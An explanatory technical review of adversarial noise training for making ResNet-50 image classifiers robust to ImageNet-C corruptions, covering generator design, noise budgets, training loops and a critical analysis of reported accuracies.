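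Both kinds of perturbation can reduce accuracy on the balanced test data when the spurious feature is strongly correlated with the label and easier to separate into classes than the core feature. Largest-change perturbations can improve accuracy when the correlation is moderate, or when it is strong but the core feature is easier to separate. Experiments on synthetic data showed the same pattern, including with standard adversarial training, which recomputes the perturbations at every step. Wang and colleagues did not test image corruptions, and it is hard to measure how separable each feature is in real photographs. Their result therefore can't yet be used to predict whether adversarial training will help a particular network in fog.

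## Adversarial noise training: how the noise generator and the classifier are trained

In adversarial noise training (ANT), a small network called the noise generator learns the harmful noise distribution that the classifier trains on. Rusak and colleagues developed the method from Gaussian noise training and kept several of its settings.

### Gaussian noise training with a tuned noise level

Rusak and colleagues' version adds independent Gaussian noise to half of the images in each batch and leaves the rest clean. A clip function then sets pixel values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1, since a pixel can't be darker than black or brighter than white.

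Rusak and colleagues started with a ResNet-50 that had ordinary ImageNet training and trained it further (fine-tuning), using stochastic gradient descent with momentum 0.9 and batches of 70 images. According to the *Appendix to Increasing the robustness of DNNs against image corruptions*, the learning rate started at 0.001, the last rate of the network's original training. Once training converged, they divided the rate by ten and continued. This helped a lot, but dividing it again made no difference. Fine-tuning took between 30 and 90 epochs (passes through the training set). Training from random weights for 120 epochs gave worse results.

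The standard deviation $\sigma$ of the noise mattered most. Of the values Rusak and colleagues tried, ResNet-50 did best at about 0.5, which is stronger than any Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C, where $\sigma$ runs from 0.08 to 0.38. They argue that weaker noise leaves images too similar to clean ones for the network to learn much from them, while with stronger noise the network fits that particular noise and generalises less. They think earlier studies found little benefit from noise training because the noise was too weak or far too strong.

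They also tried drawing $\sigma$ for each image from the benchmark's own five levels. Compared with a fixed 0.5, this raised accuracy on the three noise corruptions by about seven points but lowered it on the 12 non-noise corruptions from 47.1% to 45.2%. Because the non-noise corruptions are the ones that matter here, ANT also keeps the size of its noise fixed. The value of 0.5 was chosen using scores on ImageNet-C itself, which favours this baseline a little. But the best value on the corrupted digits of MNIST-C was also about 0.5, so the choice is unlikely to suit only one benchmark.

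### The noise generator

The generator's only input is an array of independent Gaussian numbers $z$, the same size as the image, and its output is an array of noise. Training needs only samples, each produced by one pass through the generator, so Rusak and colleagues never write down a formula for the probability of a noise pattern.

The generator for independent noise has four convolutional layers with 1x1 kernels. A convolution computes each output pixel from a small window of input pixels, using the same weights everywhere in the picture, and with a 1x1 kernel the window is a single pixel. Let $z_p$ be the three colour values of the input at pixel $p$. The noise at that pixel, before rescaling, is

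$$g_\phi(z)_p = z_p + W_4\,r\big(W_3\,r(W_2\,r(W_1 z_p+b_1)+b_2)+b_3\big)+b_4,$$

where $r$ replaces negative numbers with zero, and the matrices $W$ and vectors $b$ are the parameters $\phi$ that the generator learns. The first three layers each produce 20 numbers per pixel, and the last produces three, one for each colour. That makes 80 + 420 + 420 + 63 = 983 parameters, against about 25.6 million in ResNet-50.

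Because the kernels are 1x1, the noise at pixel $p$ depends only on $z_p$. The inputs at different pixels are independent, so the noise at different pixels is independent too, whatever the weights are. The layers do mix the colour channels, so the red and green values of one pixel can be correlated, and the generator can learn to produce coloured specks as well as grey ones.

The first $z_p$ in the formula is a residual connection, which carries the input straight to the output. Rusak and colleagues start the weights at small values, so the other term is close to zero at first and the generator returns ordinary Gaussian noise. Training then changes the shape of the distribution. This requires the function $r$, because a purely linear generator could only rescale and recolor the Gaussian input, which would leave it Gaussian. With $r$, the generator can learn, for instance, noise that leaves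 most pixels nearly unchanged and alters a few strongly. Some of the learned noise resembled the independent noise in ImageNet-C, which is one reason to judge the method on the non-noise corruptions.

To permit spatial correlation, Rusak and colleagues change only the second layer, giving it 3x3 kernels. Each noise value then depends on the layer's inputs at nine pixels, and neighbouring values share some of these inputs. By the same arithmetic, the parameter count rises to 4,183. A reimplementation needs to pad the layer's input with a one-pixel border, because a 3x3 convolution otherwise shrinks the image by two pixels in height and width, and the residual connection no longer lines up. The generator can still produce independent noise, or it can make neighbouring values change together or in opposite directions.

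### Keeping the noise at a fixed length

Without a limit on size, the generator could raise the classifier's loss simply by making the noise stronger. Rusak and colleagues therefore rescale every noise pattern to the same Euclidean length $\varepsilon$. Clipping pixel values to the valid range complicates this because it shortens the noise, since a bright pixel has little room to become brighter. For example, Gaussian noise with $\sigma=0.5$ on a 224-by-224 colour image has a length of about 194 before clipping and about 135 after it.

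The task is to find a scale $\eta$ for which the change has the right length after clipping:

$$\big\|\mathrm{clip}(x+\eta\delta)-x\big\|_2=\varepsilon.$$

Repeated guessing would find it, but slowly, and the generator could not learn through the guesses because they have no usable gradient. Rauber and Bethge (2020), in *Fast Differentiable Clipping-Aware Normalization and Rescaling*, solve the equation exactly. Let $c_i$ be the room that value $i$ has in the direction of its noise, which is $1-x_i$ if $\delta_i$ is positive and $x_i$ if it is negative. The squared length after clipping is

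$$\sum_i \min\big(\eta^2\delta_i^2,\ c_i^2\big).$$

As $\eta^2$ grows, each term rises in a straight line until its value hits black or white, and then stays constant. The sum is therefore made of straight segments, with a bend wherever another value hits its limit, at $\eta^2=c_i^2/\delta_i^2$. The algorithm sorts these bends, adds up the segments until the total reaches $\varepsilon^2$, and reads off the scale within that segment:

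$$\eta=\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon^2-\sum_{\text{clipped}}c_i^2}{\sum_{\text{unclipped}}\delta_i^2}}\,.$$

For example, suppose an image has two pixel values, 0.5 and 0.9, the noise is +1 on both, and the required length is 0.4. Ordinary rescaling sets $\eta=0.4/\sqrt{2}\approx0.28$, but the second value can rise by only 0.1 before reaching the maximum of 1, so the change has length 0.3. The formula gives $\eta=\sqrt{0.16-0.01}\approx0.39$, so the first value rises by 0.39 and the second by 0.1, and the change has the required length.

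Because $\eta$ is an explicit function of the noise, gradients pass through the rescaling to the generator's weights. Rescaling makes the noise at different pixels slightly dependent, since all pixels share one factor, but that factor barely changes from draw to draw when it is computed from a sum over about fifty thousand pixels. It varies more between images, because clipping removes more of the noise in very dark or bright ones.

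Rusak and colleagues also tried letting $\varepsilon$ grow as the classifier became more accurate. They saw no improvement and kept the simpler fixed length.

### The min-max objective

The classifier and the generator train against each other on a single quantity:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_\phi\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{N}(0,I)}\;L\big(\theta,\ \mathrm{clip}(x+\eta\,g_\phi(z)),\ y\big).$$

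Training updates the generator's parameters $\phi$ to raise the average loss and the classifier's parameters $\theta$ to lower it. All the randomness comes from $z$, whose distribution is fixed, so ordinary backpropagation from the loss through the classifier, the clipping and the rescaling to the generator gives the gradient for $\phi$.

Adversarial noise training maximizes the classifier's average loss over all images, so the generator must use a single noise distribution for all of them. Norm-bounded adversarial training instead maximizes the loss for each image separately, then averages the results. For perturbations of equal norm, the generator can never raise the average loss more than the per-image search can, because the search could have chosen any pattern the generator draws.

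Universal perturbations also have the maximum outside the average, but the adversary there chooses a fixed pattern. Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *Increasing the robustness of DNNs against image corruptions*, a longer version of the same study, point out that such a pattern can contain features that span the whole picture. Adversarial noise can't, because the generator treats every position alike. For a 224-by-224 colour image the choices compare as follows:

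| Training | What the adversary chooses | How many numbers | Tied to the image? | Tied to positions in the picture? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm-bounded | a pattern for each image | 150,528 per image | yes | yes |
| Universal perturbation | one pattern for all images | 150,528 in total | no | yes |
| ANT1x1 | a noise distribution | 983 | no | no |
| ANT3x3 | a noise distribution | 4,183 | no | no |

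ANT brings the training problem closer to what ImageNet-C measures, because the adversary controls only the noise distribution and training still averages over random draws from it.

Even with this restriction, the adversary is much more harmful than plain noise. Rusak and colleagues drew a noise pattern for each test image, scaled it up until the network misclassified the image, and recorded the median length. For an ordinary ResNet-50, the median was 39.0 with Gaussian noise and 39.1 with uniform noise, but only 15.7 with learned independent noise. Since none of these noises is correlated between pixels, the difference comes from the shape of the distribution alone. The 15.7 is the mean for four generators with different random starts, with a standard deviation of 0.6, so the search seems fairly dependable against a fixed classifier.

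### The training loop

Nobody can solve the min-max problem exactly for networks of this size, so training alternates between the two players. On ImageNet the classifier again starts as a ResNet-50 with ordinary training, and a batch has 70 images. One round goes like this:

1. Leave 35 images (50%) clean.
2. Add noise from the current generator to 21 images (30%), with a new random input for each.
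3. Add noise from earlier versions of the generator, picked at random from saved copies, to the other 14 (20%).
4. Subtract the colour averages and divide by the standard deviations that the pretrained network expects. This has to come after the noise and the clipping, because the limits of 0 and 1 apply to raw pixel values.
5. Update the classifier to lower its loss on the whole batch, with the same optimiser and learning rates as in Gaussian noise training.
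6. Update the current generator to raise the classifier's loss, using the Adam optimiser with a learning rate of 0.0001.

The program saves a copy of the generator at regular intervals for step 3. Every 0.33 epochs, it also pauses the loop, trains a new generator from scratch against the current classifier, and replaces the old generator with the new one. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images, so this happens roughly every 6,000 batches, and the 80 epochs of training use about 240 generators.

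The clean images preserve accuracy on clean photographs and guard against overfitting to one noise level. They may matter more in ANT than in Gaussian noise training, because ANT rescales every noise pattern to the same length, so only the clean half of the batch contains images with less noise than that.

The saved generators keep the classifier from forgetting how to handle earlier kinds of noise. Suppose rare, strong specks do the most damage at first. The classifier learns to cope with them, the generator switches to faint static, and the classifier adapts to that. If it loses its resistance to specks in the process, the generator can return to them, and the cycle can repeat indefinitely without the classifier becoming robust to both. Rusak and colleagues took the remedy, experience replay, from reinforcement learning, where programs that learn by trial and error train repeatedly on stored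 records of past attempts. Without it, ANT1x1's accuracy on ImageNet-C was about two points lower.

Fresh generators address a different problem, which is that a generator can get stuck. It improves in small steps, so it can end up at a noise distribution that no small change would make harder for the classifier, even though a very different one would be much harder. The classifier would then keep training on noise it already largely handles. A new generator starts again from Gaussian noise, so it can reach a different distribution. Rusak and colleagues call this step crucial. They plotted the distributions that the generators reached during training and found clearly different shapes, so the classifier had trained on a wide variety of noise.

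The training loop can also include stylised training, which adds images redrawn in random painting styles to make the network rely less on texture. Each batch is then 25% clean, 30% stylised and 45% noisy images, and the noise comes with roughly equal probability from the current generator and from earlier ones.

### How far a 3x3 layer reaches

The simplest correlated noise that the 3x3 layer can approximate is a moving average, in which each value is the mean of the nine inputs in the block around it. If the inputs are independent with variance $s^2$, each average has variance $s^2/9$. Two averages that share $k$ inputs have covariance $ks^2/81$, so their correlation is $k/9$:

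| Distance along a row or column | Shared inputs | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 pixel | 6 | 0.67 |
| 2 pixels | 3 | 0.33 |
| 3 pixels or more | 0 | 0 |

Diagonal neighbours share four inputs and have a correlation of 0.44. Values three pixels apart share no inputs, so the correlation in the last row is zero whatever weights the generator learns. Rusak and colleagues use "correlation length" in this sense when they give it as 3x3 pixels. By the other definition, the distance at which correlation falls to 37%, this moving average has a correlation length of just under two pixels.

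The residual connection reduces the correlation because it adds each pixel's own input to its noise value. If the generator returned an equally weighted sum of the input and the moving average, neighbouring pixels would have a correlation of only 0.22. A new ANT3x3 generator therefore starts with almost independent noise, and approaches a correlation of 0.67 only if training makes the 3x3 layer's contribution much larger than the input.

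Three pixels are 1.3% of the width of a 224-pixel image. The size of the benchmark's snowflakes can be estimated from an adapted version of the program that draws them, which is part of YAMLE, an open-source machine-learning library. The program starts from independent noise, enlarges it by a factor of 2 to 4.5, keeps only the brightest patches and smears them with a motion blur whose kernel is 21 to 25 pixels long. The resulting streaks are a few pixels wide and perhaps twenty long. ANT3x3 can match their width but not their length.

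Fog is even harder for the noise generator to imitate. The YAMLE code starts with random variation at the scale of the whole picture, then repeatedly halves the scale, reducing the amplitude by a factor of about two to four each time. At a scale of four pixels, the amplitude is below 2% of its starting value, even in the heaviest fog. Almost all of the variation is therefore at distances where noise from the 3x3 generator is independent. The code also rescales the result so that the brightest values fit the permitted range, which for a typical photograph reduces the scene's contrast to between 25% and 40% of its original value. Additive noise that doesn't depend on the image can't reproduce this loss of contrast, however far its correlation extends.

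In principle, it is easy to correlate the noise over longer distances by adding 3x3 layers to the generator. Each layer widens the block of input pixels that affect an output pixel by two pixels, so twelve layers would span 25. Rusak and colleagues suggest combining generators with different correlation lengths as future work, along with noise that multiplies the image's values or deforms it locally.

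### The two noise budgets

ANT1x1 uses a length of $\varepsilon=135$, and ANT3x3 uses 70. Dividing by the square root of the number of values in an image turns these into a typical (root-mean-square) change per value:

$$\frac{135}{\sqrt{150{,}528}}\approx0.35,\qquad \frac{70}{\sqrt{150{,}528}}\approx0.18.$$

On a brightness scale from 0 to 255, that is about 89 levels for ANT1x1 and 46 for ANT3x3. Norm-bounded training on ImageNet or CIFAR-10 typically allows changes of a few levels.

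The length of 135 comes from the tuned Gaussian noise. With $\sigma=0.5$, clipping reduces the root-mean-square change to about 0.36 for a mid-grey value and 0.34 for a black or white one, which agrees with 0.35 over a whole image. Rusak and colleagues searched for the best length separately on MNIST and found 10. An MNIST image has 784 values, so this is 0.36 per value, nearly the same as on ImageNet.

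The correlated noise has about half the length, and so about a quarter of the energy ($(70/135)^2\approx0.27$). According to the *Appendix*, a generator with 3x3 kernels has more freedom to find harmful noise, so Rusak and colleagues matched the two versions by difficulty, lowering this generator's budget until training losses and accuracies were similar.

ANT3x3's noise can be half as long as ANT1x1's and about as hard for the classifier, because local averaging removes less of it. Averaging over a three-by-three block reduces the standard deviation of ANT1x1's noise from 0.35 to 0.116. If ANT3x3's noise were a pure moving average, the same operation would reduce its standard deviation only from 0.18 to 0.127. The classifier can average away most of ANT1x1's extra energy, and the remaining noise is about equally strong in the two cases.

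Matching difficulty is a reasonable choice, because correlated noise at the full strength of 135 might have hidden too much of the picture for the classifier to learn anything. But ANT3x3 then differs from ANT1x1 in both the strength and the correlation of its noise, and the choice of strength had mattered a great deal in Gaussian noise training. Either difference could explain a gap between their scores on snow or fog.

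## Adversarial noise training: what local correlation adds and costs

Adding local correlation alone to adversarial noise training raised accuracy on snow but slightly lowered average accuracy. The table gives the ImageNet-C accuracies, in percent, that Rusak and colleagues report for ResNet-50. They trained the noise networks themselves and took the purely stylised network and AugMix from other groups.

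| Training | Clean images | All 15 corruptions | 12 non-noise corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1 | 39.2 | 42.3 |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.5 | 75.9 | 49.4 | 47.1 |
| ANT1x1 | 76.0 | 51.1 | 47.7 |
| ANT3x3 | 76.1 | 50.4 | 47.0 |
| Stylised, no noise | 74.6 | 45.2 | 46.6 |
| ANT1x1 with stylised | 74.9 | 52.2 | 49.2 |
| ANT3x3 with stylised | 74.1 | 52.6 | 50.6 |
| AugMix | 77.5 | 48.3 | 50.4 |

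Most of the improvement comes from training on noise of any kind. On the non-noise corruptions, tuned Gaussian noise adds 4.8 points to ordinary training, and replacing it with the worst independent noise the generator can produce adds another 0.6. Allowing that noise to be correlated loses 0.7 points, which leaves ANT3x3 about level with Gaussian noise. ANT3x3 beats Gaussian noise by a point on the full benchmark only because it averages about 64% on the three noise corruptions, against 58% for Gaussian noise.

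The small gain from the adversary is surprising given how well ANT1x1 resists adversarial noise. When Rusak and colleagues trained fresh generators against each finished network, the median length of noise that fooled it was 15.7 with ordinary training, 31.8 with Gaussian noise training and 95.4 with ANT1x1. ANT1x1 thus tripled the resistance to worst-case independent noise achieved by Gaussian noise training, but gained only about half a point on blur, weather and digital corruptions. It gained nothing on the corrupted digits of MNIST-C, where both methods scored 92.4%, against 86.9% for ordinary training.

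### Snow against the other corruptions

The breakdown by corruption shows where correlation helped. Rusak and colleagues give these figures as whole percentages, and the last row averages them:

| Corruption | Gaussian | ANT1x1 | ANT3x3 | Gaussian + stylised | ANT1x1 + stylised | ANT3x3 + stylised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 47 | 47 | 44 | 41 | 46 | 41 |
| Frosted glass | 38 | 37 | 36 | 39 | 38 | 39 |
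| Motion blur | 43 | 43 | 42 | 47 | 46 | 46 |
| Zoom blur | 42 | 40 | 38 | 36 | 39 | 37 |
| Snow | 35 | 36 | 39 | 48 | 42 | 48 |
| Frost | 44 | 46 | 46 | 49 | 47 | 52 |
| Fog | 44 | 44 | 44 | 57 | 49 | 55 |
| Brightness | 68 | 70 | 69 | 67 | 69 | 68 |
| Contrast | 39 | 43 | 41 | 53 | 47 | 49 |
| Elastic distortion | 50 | 49 | 49 | 54 | 50 | 53 |
| Pixelation | 55 | 55 | 55 | 57 | 57 | 59 |
| JPEG compression | 62 | 62 | 61 | 58 | 60 | 59 |
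| Average | 47.3 | 47.7 | 47.0 | 50.5 | 49.2 | 50.5 |

Without stylised images, snow is the only one of the 12 corruptions on which ANT3x3 beats ANT1x1, by 39% to 36%. Rusak and colleagues attribute this to the generator producing patterns that look like snow, which is plausible because noise correlated over three pixels can match the width of the benchmark's snowflakes. Fog, which varies over much longer distances, did not improve. All four blurs got worse by one to three points, and contrast got worse by two.

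The snow result is ANT's most direct support for the idea that training noise should resemble the corruption. But the difference is only three points between two training runs, and Rusak and colleagues don't report how much snow accuracy varies across repeated runs. Snow-like noise also isn't necessary to reach this accuracy, since stylised training without any noise reaches 41% on snow and AugMix reaches 40%, both slightly above ANT3x3.

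### What the other parts of the method contribute

Rusak and colleagues varied several parts of ANT1x1, but not of ANT3x3. When they removed experience replay, which mixes in noise from earlier generators, accuracy fell from 51.1% to 48.9% on the full benchmark and from 47.7% to 46.5% on the non-noise corruptions. Both figures are below those for plain Gaussian noise, so adversarial training improves on Gaussian noise only if the classifier keeps training on earlier noise.

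In another variant, the classifier trained on noise drawn at random from the learned distributions. It did as well as regular ANT1x1 on the full benchmark (51.1%) and slightly worse on the non-noise corruptions (47.3%). Rusak and colleagues describe this test in only a sentence or two, but if the distributions were fixed in advance, the result suggests that the variety of the noise matters more than training against a generator that adapts to the classifier.

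They also changed the depth of the generator (accuracy in percent):

| Generator layers | Parameters | Clean images | All 15 corruptions | 12 non-noise corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 75.1 | 49.5 | 46.6 |
| 2 | 143 | 75.5 | 50.8 | 47.2 |
| 3 | 563 | 75.3 | 50.7 | 47.2 |
| 4 (standard) | 983 | 76.0 | 51.1 | 47.7 |
| 5 | 1,403 | 74.0 | 50.7 | 47.0 |

The one-layer generator is linear, so its noise is still Gaussian, and training with it works about as well as training with Gaussian noise. A second layer raises accuracy on the full benchmark by 1.3 points. Further layers make little difference.

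The depth experiment gives a rough idea of how far to trust small gaps between ANT networks. Generators with two to five layers all produce independent noise and differ only in how flexibly they can shape it, yet the resulting networks range from 47.0% to 47.7% on the non-noise corruptions. ANT1x1 and ANT3x3 also differ by 0.7 points, and that comparison uses ANT1x1's most favourable result, because the standard four-layer generator is the best of the five. The gap is therefore weak evidence that correlation does harm, and ANT1x1's 0.6-point advantage over Gaussian noise is no more reliable.

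ANT1x1 also helps a different architecture, DenseNet-121, which has about a third as many parameters as ResNet-50. Its accuracy on the non-noise corruptions rose from 44.0% to 46.8%, about half of ResNet-50's gain. Rusak and colleagues did not train a DenseNet with correlated noise, so the snow result comes from only one architecture.

### Weaker noise as an alternative explanation

ANT3x3's noise also has only about half the norm of ANT1x1's (70 versus 135), which could account for some of the differences in the table.

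Rusak and colleagues' Gaussian noise experiments show what weaker noise does by itself, because the benchmark's own five levels are all weaker than the fixed 0.5 (accuracy in percent, averaged from the rounded figures):

| Training | Four blurs | Snow | Pixelation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.5 | 42.5 | 35 | 55 |
| Gaussian noise, σ from 0.08 to 0.38 | 38.5 | 34 | 50 |
| ANT1x1, length 135 | 41.8 | 36 | 55 |
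| ANT3x3, length 70 | 40.0 | 39 | 55 |

Weaker Gaussian noise lowered accuracy on blur by four points, so ANT3x3's smaller budget could explain some or all of its loss on blur. The smaller budget is a harder explanation for the gain on snow, because weaker Gaussian noise did slightly worse there. Correlation may therefore have helped on snow while the smaller budget hurt on blur, in which case the overall average understates how much correlation can help. This comparison is only suggestive, because the second Gaussian network used several noise levels as well as weaker noise than the first, and it lost accuracy on pixelation while ANT3x3 did not.

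Two further training runs would do much to settle the question. Training ANT1x1 with a length of 70 would show the effect of weaker noise without correlation, and training ANT3x3 at several lengths would show whether 70 is a good choice for it. The published results include neither. The length of 135 also had an advantage because it corresponds to the Gaussian noise level that scored best on ImageNet-C, whereas Rusak and colleagues chose 70 to equalise difficulty, not for its accuracy.

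Even a comparison at equal length would leave the adversary's role unclear. Training on a fixed distribution of correlated noise, without a generator, would show how much of any gain comes from correlation alone. Rusak and colleagues include a fixed-distribution baseline for independent noise, Gaussian noise training, but none for correlated noise.

### Overfitting to the noise corruptions

Rusak and colleagues also added correlation because ANT1x1's learned noise sometimes resembled the independent noise in ImageNet-C. For the same reason, they put ANT1x1's score on the full benchmark in brackets, as they do for Gaussian noise training. They don't bracket ANT3x3's score because they consider its noise "different enough to not cause overfitting" to the noise corruptions.

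The scores give little support to this argument. If correlated noise made a network specialise less in independent noise, ANT3x3 should have a smaller gap than ANT1x1 between its scores on noise and on other corruptions. ANT1x1 averages 65.0% on the three noises and 47.7% on the other corruptions, while ANT3x3 averages 64.3% and 47.0%, so the gap is 17.3 points for both. On the three noises, ANT3x3 is within about a point of the network trained on the benchmark's own levels of Gaussian noise, which averages 65.3%, while AugMix, which adds no noise, averages 40%.

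Kireev and colleagues point out that the residual connection in ANT3x3's generator leaves a Gaussian component in the final noise, so its training partly overlaps with the corruptions in the test. High accuracy on independent noise is therefore less impressive than it would be if ANT3x3 had trained only on strongly correlated noise. Rusak and colleagues print samples of the correlated noise but don't measure how strongly neighbouring pixels vary together, so the size of the overlap is unclear.

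How ANT3x3 compares with methods that use no noise depends on whether the noise corruptions are counted. It beats AugMix on the full benchmark, 50.4% to 48.3%, but AugMix is ahead on the non-noise corruptions, 50.4% to 47.0%, and has higher clean accuracy.

### Stylised training and its missing control

ANT3x3 looks much better when combined with stylised training. The combined network has the highest accuracy Rusak and colleagues report, both with the noise corruptions (52.6%) and without them (50.6%). ANT1x1 with stylised training reaches 49.2% on the non-noise corruptions. Correlation lowered accuracy by 0.7 points without stylised training, but here it seems to raise it by 1.4, and snow accuracy rises from 42% to 48%.

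Whether correlation explains this gain depends on what ordinary Gaussian noise achieves with the same stylised images. The main results omit that combination, but the preprint's appendix includes it in the breakdown by corruption. Averaging its 12 non-noise figures gives 50.5%, the same as for ANT3x3 with stylised training.

Rounding could hide a small difference. Each figure can be off by up to half a point, but the errors mostly cancel across 12 figures, so the average is probably within about 0.2 points of the exact value. The same calculation for the other five networks in the table gives averages within 0.15 points of those Rusak and colleagues report. Plain Gaussian noise with stylised images therefore does as well as the adversarial, locally correlated version on the non-noise corruptions, to within a few tenths of a point.

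With stylised training added, the network trained on Gaussian noise also matches ANT3x3 on snow, at 48%. Compared with ANT1x1 with stylised training, both are six points better on snow, at least six better on fog and five worse on defocus blur. The Gaussian noise was neither correlated nor adversarial, so neither property is necessary for this pattern. Stylised images added only 1.5 points to ANT1x1, compared with 3.4 to Gaussian noise training and 3.6 to ANT3x3. Rusak and colleagues don't explain why ANT1x1 gained less.

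ANT3x3 with stylised training still leads on the full benchmark, averaging 52.6% against the control's 51.7%. The whole lead comes from the noise corruptions (61.0% against 56.3%). Among the non-noise corruptions, ANT3x3 is three points better on frost and two on pixelation, while Gaussian noise is four points better on contrast and two on fog.

The control is a single run, and Rusak and colleagues report neither its clean accuracy nor the proportions of clean, stylised and noisy images in its batches. It could have reached the same robustness while losing more clean accuracy. It also doesn't prove that correlation is useless in combination with stylised images, since correlation may have fixed whatever made ANT1x1 combine poorly with them. But someone who already trains on stylised images and Gaussian noise has no evidence here that switching to ANT3x3 would help with snow, blur or fog.

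In the abstract of the study's preprint, Rusak and colleagues credit the improvement over Gaussian noise to training against uncorrelated worst-case noise, but in the abstract of the conference version they credit it to locally correlated worst-case noise. The scores in the main results are the same in both versions. The preprint's wording fits the networks trained without stylised images, where ANT1x1 is ahead. The conference wording fits the best overall score, but the control that weakens that explanation is missing from the conference supplement, the *Appendix to Increasing the robustness of DNNs against image corruptions*.

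### The comparison on ImageNet-100

Kireev and colleagues tested ANT3x3 independently, using a ResNet-18 and the 100-class version of ImageNet. It did much better than norm-bounded adversarial training and somewhat better than Gaussian noise (accuracy in percent; severity runs from 1, the mildest, to 5):

| Training | Clean images | ImageNet-100-C | Severity 1 | Severity 3 | Severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
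| Ordinary | 86.6 | 47.5 | 70.9 | 47.3 | 25.4 |
| Adversarial, Euclidean | 86.3 | 48.4 | 70.1 | 47.8 | 27.9 |
| Gaussian noise, half the images | 83.8 | 55.2 | 73.8 | 56.9 | 34.8 |
| ANT3x3 | 85.9 | 57.7 | 74.2 | 58.9 | 39.3 |
| ANT3x3 with RLAT | 85.3 | 58.3 | 74.5 | 58.8 | 41.2 |

ANT3x3's advantage over Gaussian noise grows with severity, from 0.4 points for the mildest corruptions to 4.5 for the strongest. Adding RLAT, the relaxed form of perceptual adversarial training, raises the average by another 0.6 points, mostly at the highest severity. ANT3x3 also reduces the calibration error on corrupted images from 10.0% to 5.1%.

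However, Kireev and colleagues fine-tuned ANT3x3 from a network already trained to classify clean images, as Rusak and colleagues had done, but trained every other method from random weights. This probably favours ANT3x3, since Rusak and colleagues had found that Gaussian noise training worked worse from random weights. The clean accuracy results also suggest this. Gaussian noise training lowered clean accuracy by 2.8 points on ImageNet-100, but by only 0.2 on full ImageNet, where the network was pretrained. Starting Gaussian noise training from a pretrained network might close some of the 2.5-point gap on corrupted images.

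The comparison also leaves out ANT1x1, so it can't separate the effect of correlation from that of the adversary. Kireev and colleagues don't break the ImageNet-100-C scores down by corruption, so the noise corruptions can't be excluded from the average. Since these are three of the 15 corruptions, ANT3x3 would need to be 12.5 points better on them to account for its whole 2.5-point lead. On full ImageNet, it beat Gaussian noise training on these corruptions by about six points. A lead of that size would explain about half of the difference on ImageNet-100-C and leave a little over a point for the non-noise corruptions or the head start.

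Kireev and colleagues also tested the networks on images that differ from the training set in other ways. On photographs chosen because they mislead classifiers, for instance through unusual backgrounds, ANT3x3 scored 5.6%, slightly below ordinary training at 5.9%. On paintings, sculptures and other renditions of the objects, it scored 33.3%, against 33.2% for ordinary training. It was clearly better only on stylised images, where it scored 20.8% against 16.6%. AugMix reached 20.1% on those images, so learning correlated noise isn't necessary for that gain either.

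### Clean accuracy, computation and attacks

Fine-tuning with ANT3x3 alone leaves accuracy on clean ImageNet photographs unchanged at 76.1%. Adding stylised training lowers it to 74.1%. Most of that loss seems to come from the stylised images, since the network trained on them without noise reaches only 74.6%.

Adversarial noise training takes more computation than Gaussian noise training. Its 80 epochs of fine-tuning are within the range that Gaussian noise training needed, so the extra work comes from repeatedly training new generators. Each generator is tiny, but every update to it requires backpropagating through the whole classifier. Rusak and colleagues give no training times. The finished network doesn't need a generator, so it runs as fast as an ordinary ResNet-50.

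Rusak and colleagues fine-tuned a network for 10 epochs on speckle noise, one of the benchmark's four extra corruptions, and it reached 46.4% on the full benchmark and 44.5% without the noise corruptions. On the non-noise corruptions, its gain over ordinary training was a little under half of ANT3x3's, but it needed only an eighth of the epochs and no generator.

Adversarial noise training also gives little protection against attacks fitted to individual images. Rusak and colleagues measured this for ANT1x1 but not for ANT3x3 (accuracy in percent on ImageNet):

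| Training | No attack | Euclidean length up to 0.12 | Largest pixel change up to 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1 | 41.1 | 18.1 |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.5 | 75.9 | 49.0 | 28.1 |
| ANT1x1 | 76.0 | 50.1 | 28.6 |
| Norm-bounded adversarial | 60.5 | 58.1 | 58.5 |

These attacks are very weak. A change of 0.001 is about a quarter of one step on the 0 to 255 brightness scale, whereas research on attacks often allows changes of eight steps. Even so, the attack cuts ANT1x1's accuracy from 76.0% to 28.6%. Training with Gaussian noise gives nearly all of ANT1x1's improvement over ordinary training. Rusak and colleagues ran the test only to check that noise training had not made the network easier to attack, and it had not.

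### Where ImageNet-C accuracy stands in 2025 and 2026

The noise-trained networks of 2020 still score well among ResNet-50s trained with a conventional recipe. *Suppress and Diversify* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that, early in training, keeps the groups of first-layer filters whose output changes least when an image is corrupted, and replaces the rest with flipped, transposed or reshuffled copies of them. This raised ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-C from 39.2% to 42.7%, or to 46.3% with strong augmentation. The other methods in the paper's comparison, which include networks modelled on the visual cortex and several ways of adjusting the weights during training, range from 37.5% to 43.3%. Gaussian noise training reached 49.4% from the same starting accuracy, though part of that gain comes from training on one of the test corruptions. The paper doesn't give an average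 for the non-noise corruptions, where the comparison would be fairer.

Newer training methods have since nearly matched the mean corruption error (mCE) of 61 that ANT3x3 achieves with stylised training. Yang and colleagues report that longer training, stronger augmentation and similar refinements lower ResNet-50's mCE from 76.7 to 66.5, and that adding their own method lowers it to 61.5. The resulting network classifies 79.5% of clean images correctly, compared with 74.1% for ANT3x3 with stylised training. Their method also lowers the mCE of ConvNeXt-base, a more recent convolutional network, from 53.6 to 50.7.

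The largest gains have come from scale. *DINOv3* (2025) describes a seven-billion-parameter network trained on unlabeled images. A linear classifier trained on its output, with the network left unchanged, had an ImageNet-C error score of 19.6, the lowest among the large pretrained models in that comparison. If this score is the usual mCE, it is less than a third of ANT3x3's. However, very large training sets may already contain such corruptions, so the score is weaker evidence of robustness to unseen ones.

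## Penalising sensitivity to correlated noise without sampling it

Adversarial noise training draws random noise patterns and adds them to the training images. Structured gradient regularisation (SGR), which Roth and colleagues proposed two years earlier, trains the network only on clean images. Given a covariance matrix, it estimates the average increase in loss that noise with that covariance would cause, and adds this estimate to the training objective as a penalty.

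A penalty avoids some problems with sampling. A few random draws cover few of the patterns the noise could take, and training on many noisy copies of every image is slow. A network trained on one attack's perturbations can also overfit to that attack. The same four researchers had compared the two approaches for image-generating networks in *Stabilizing Training of Generative Adversarial Networks through Regularization* (2017), and noted that explicit noise adds random variation to training that a penalty doesn't.

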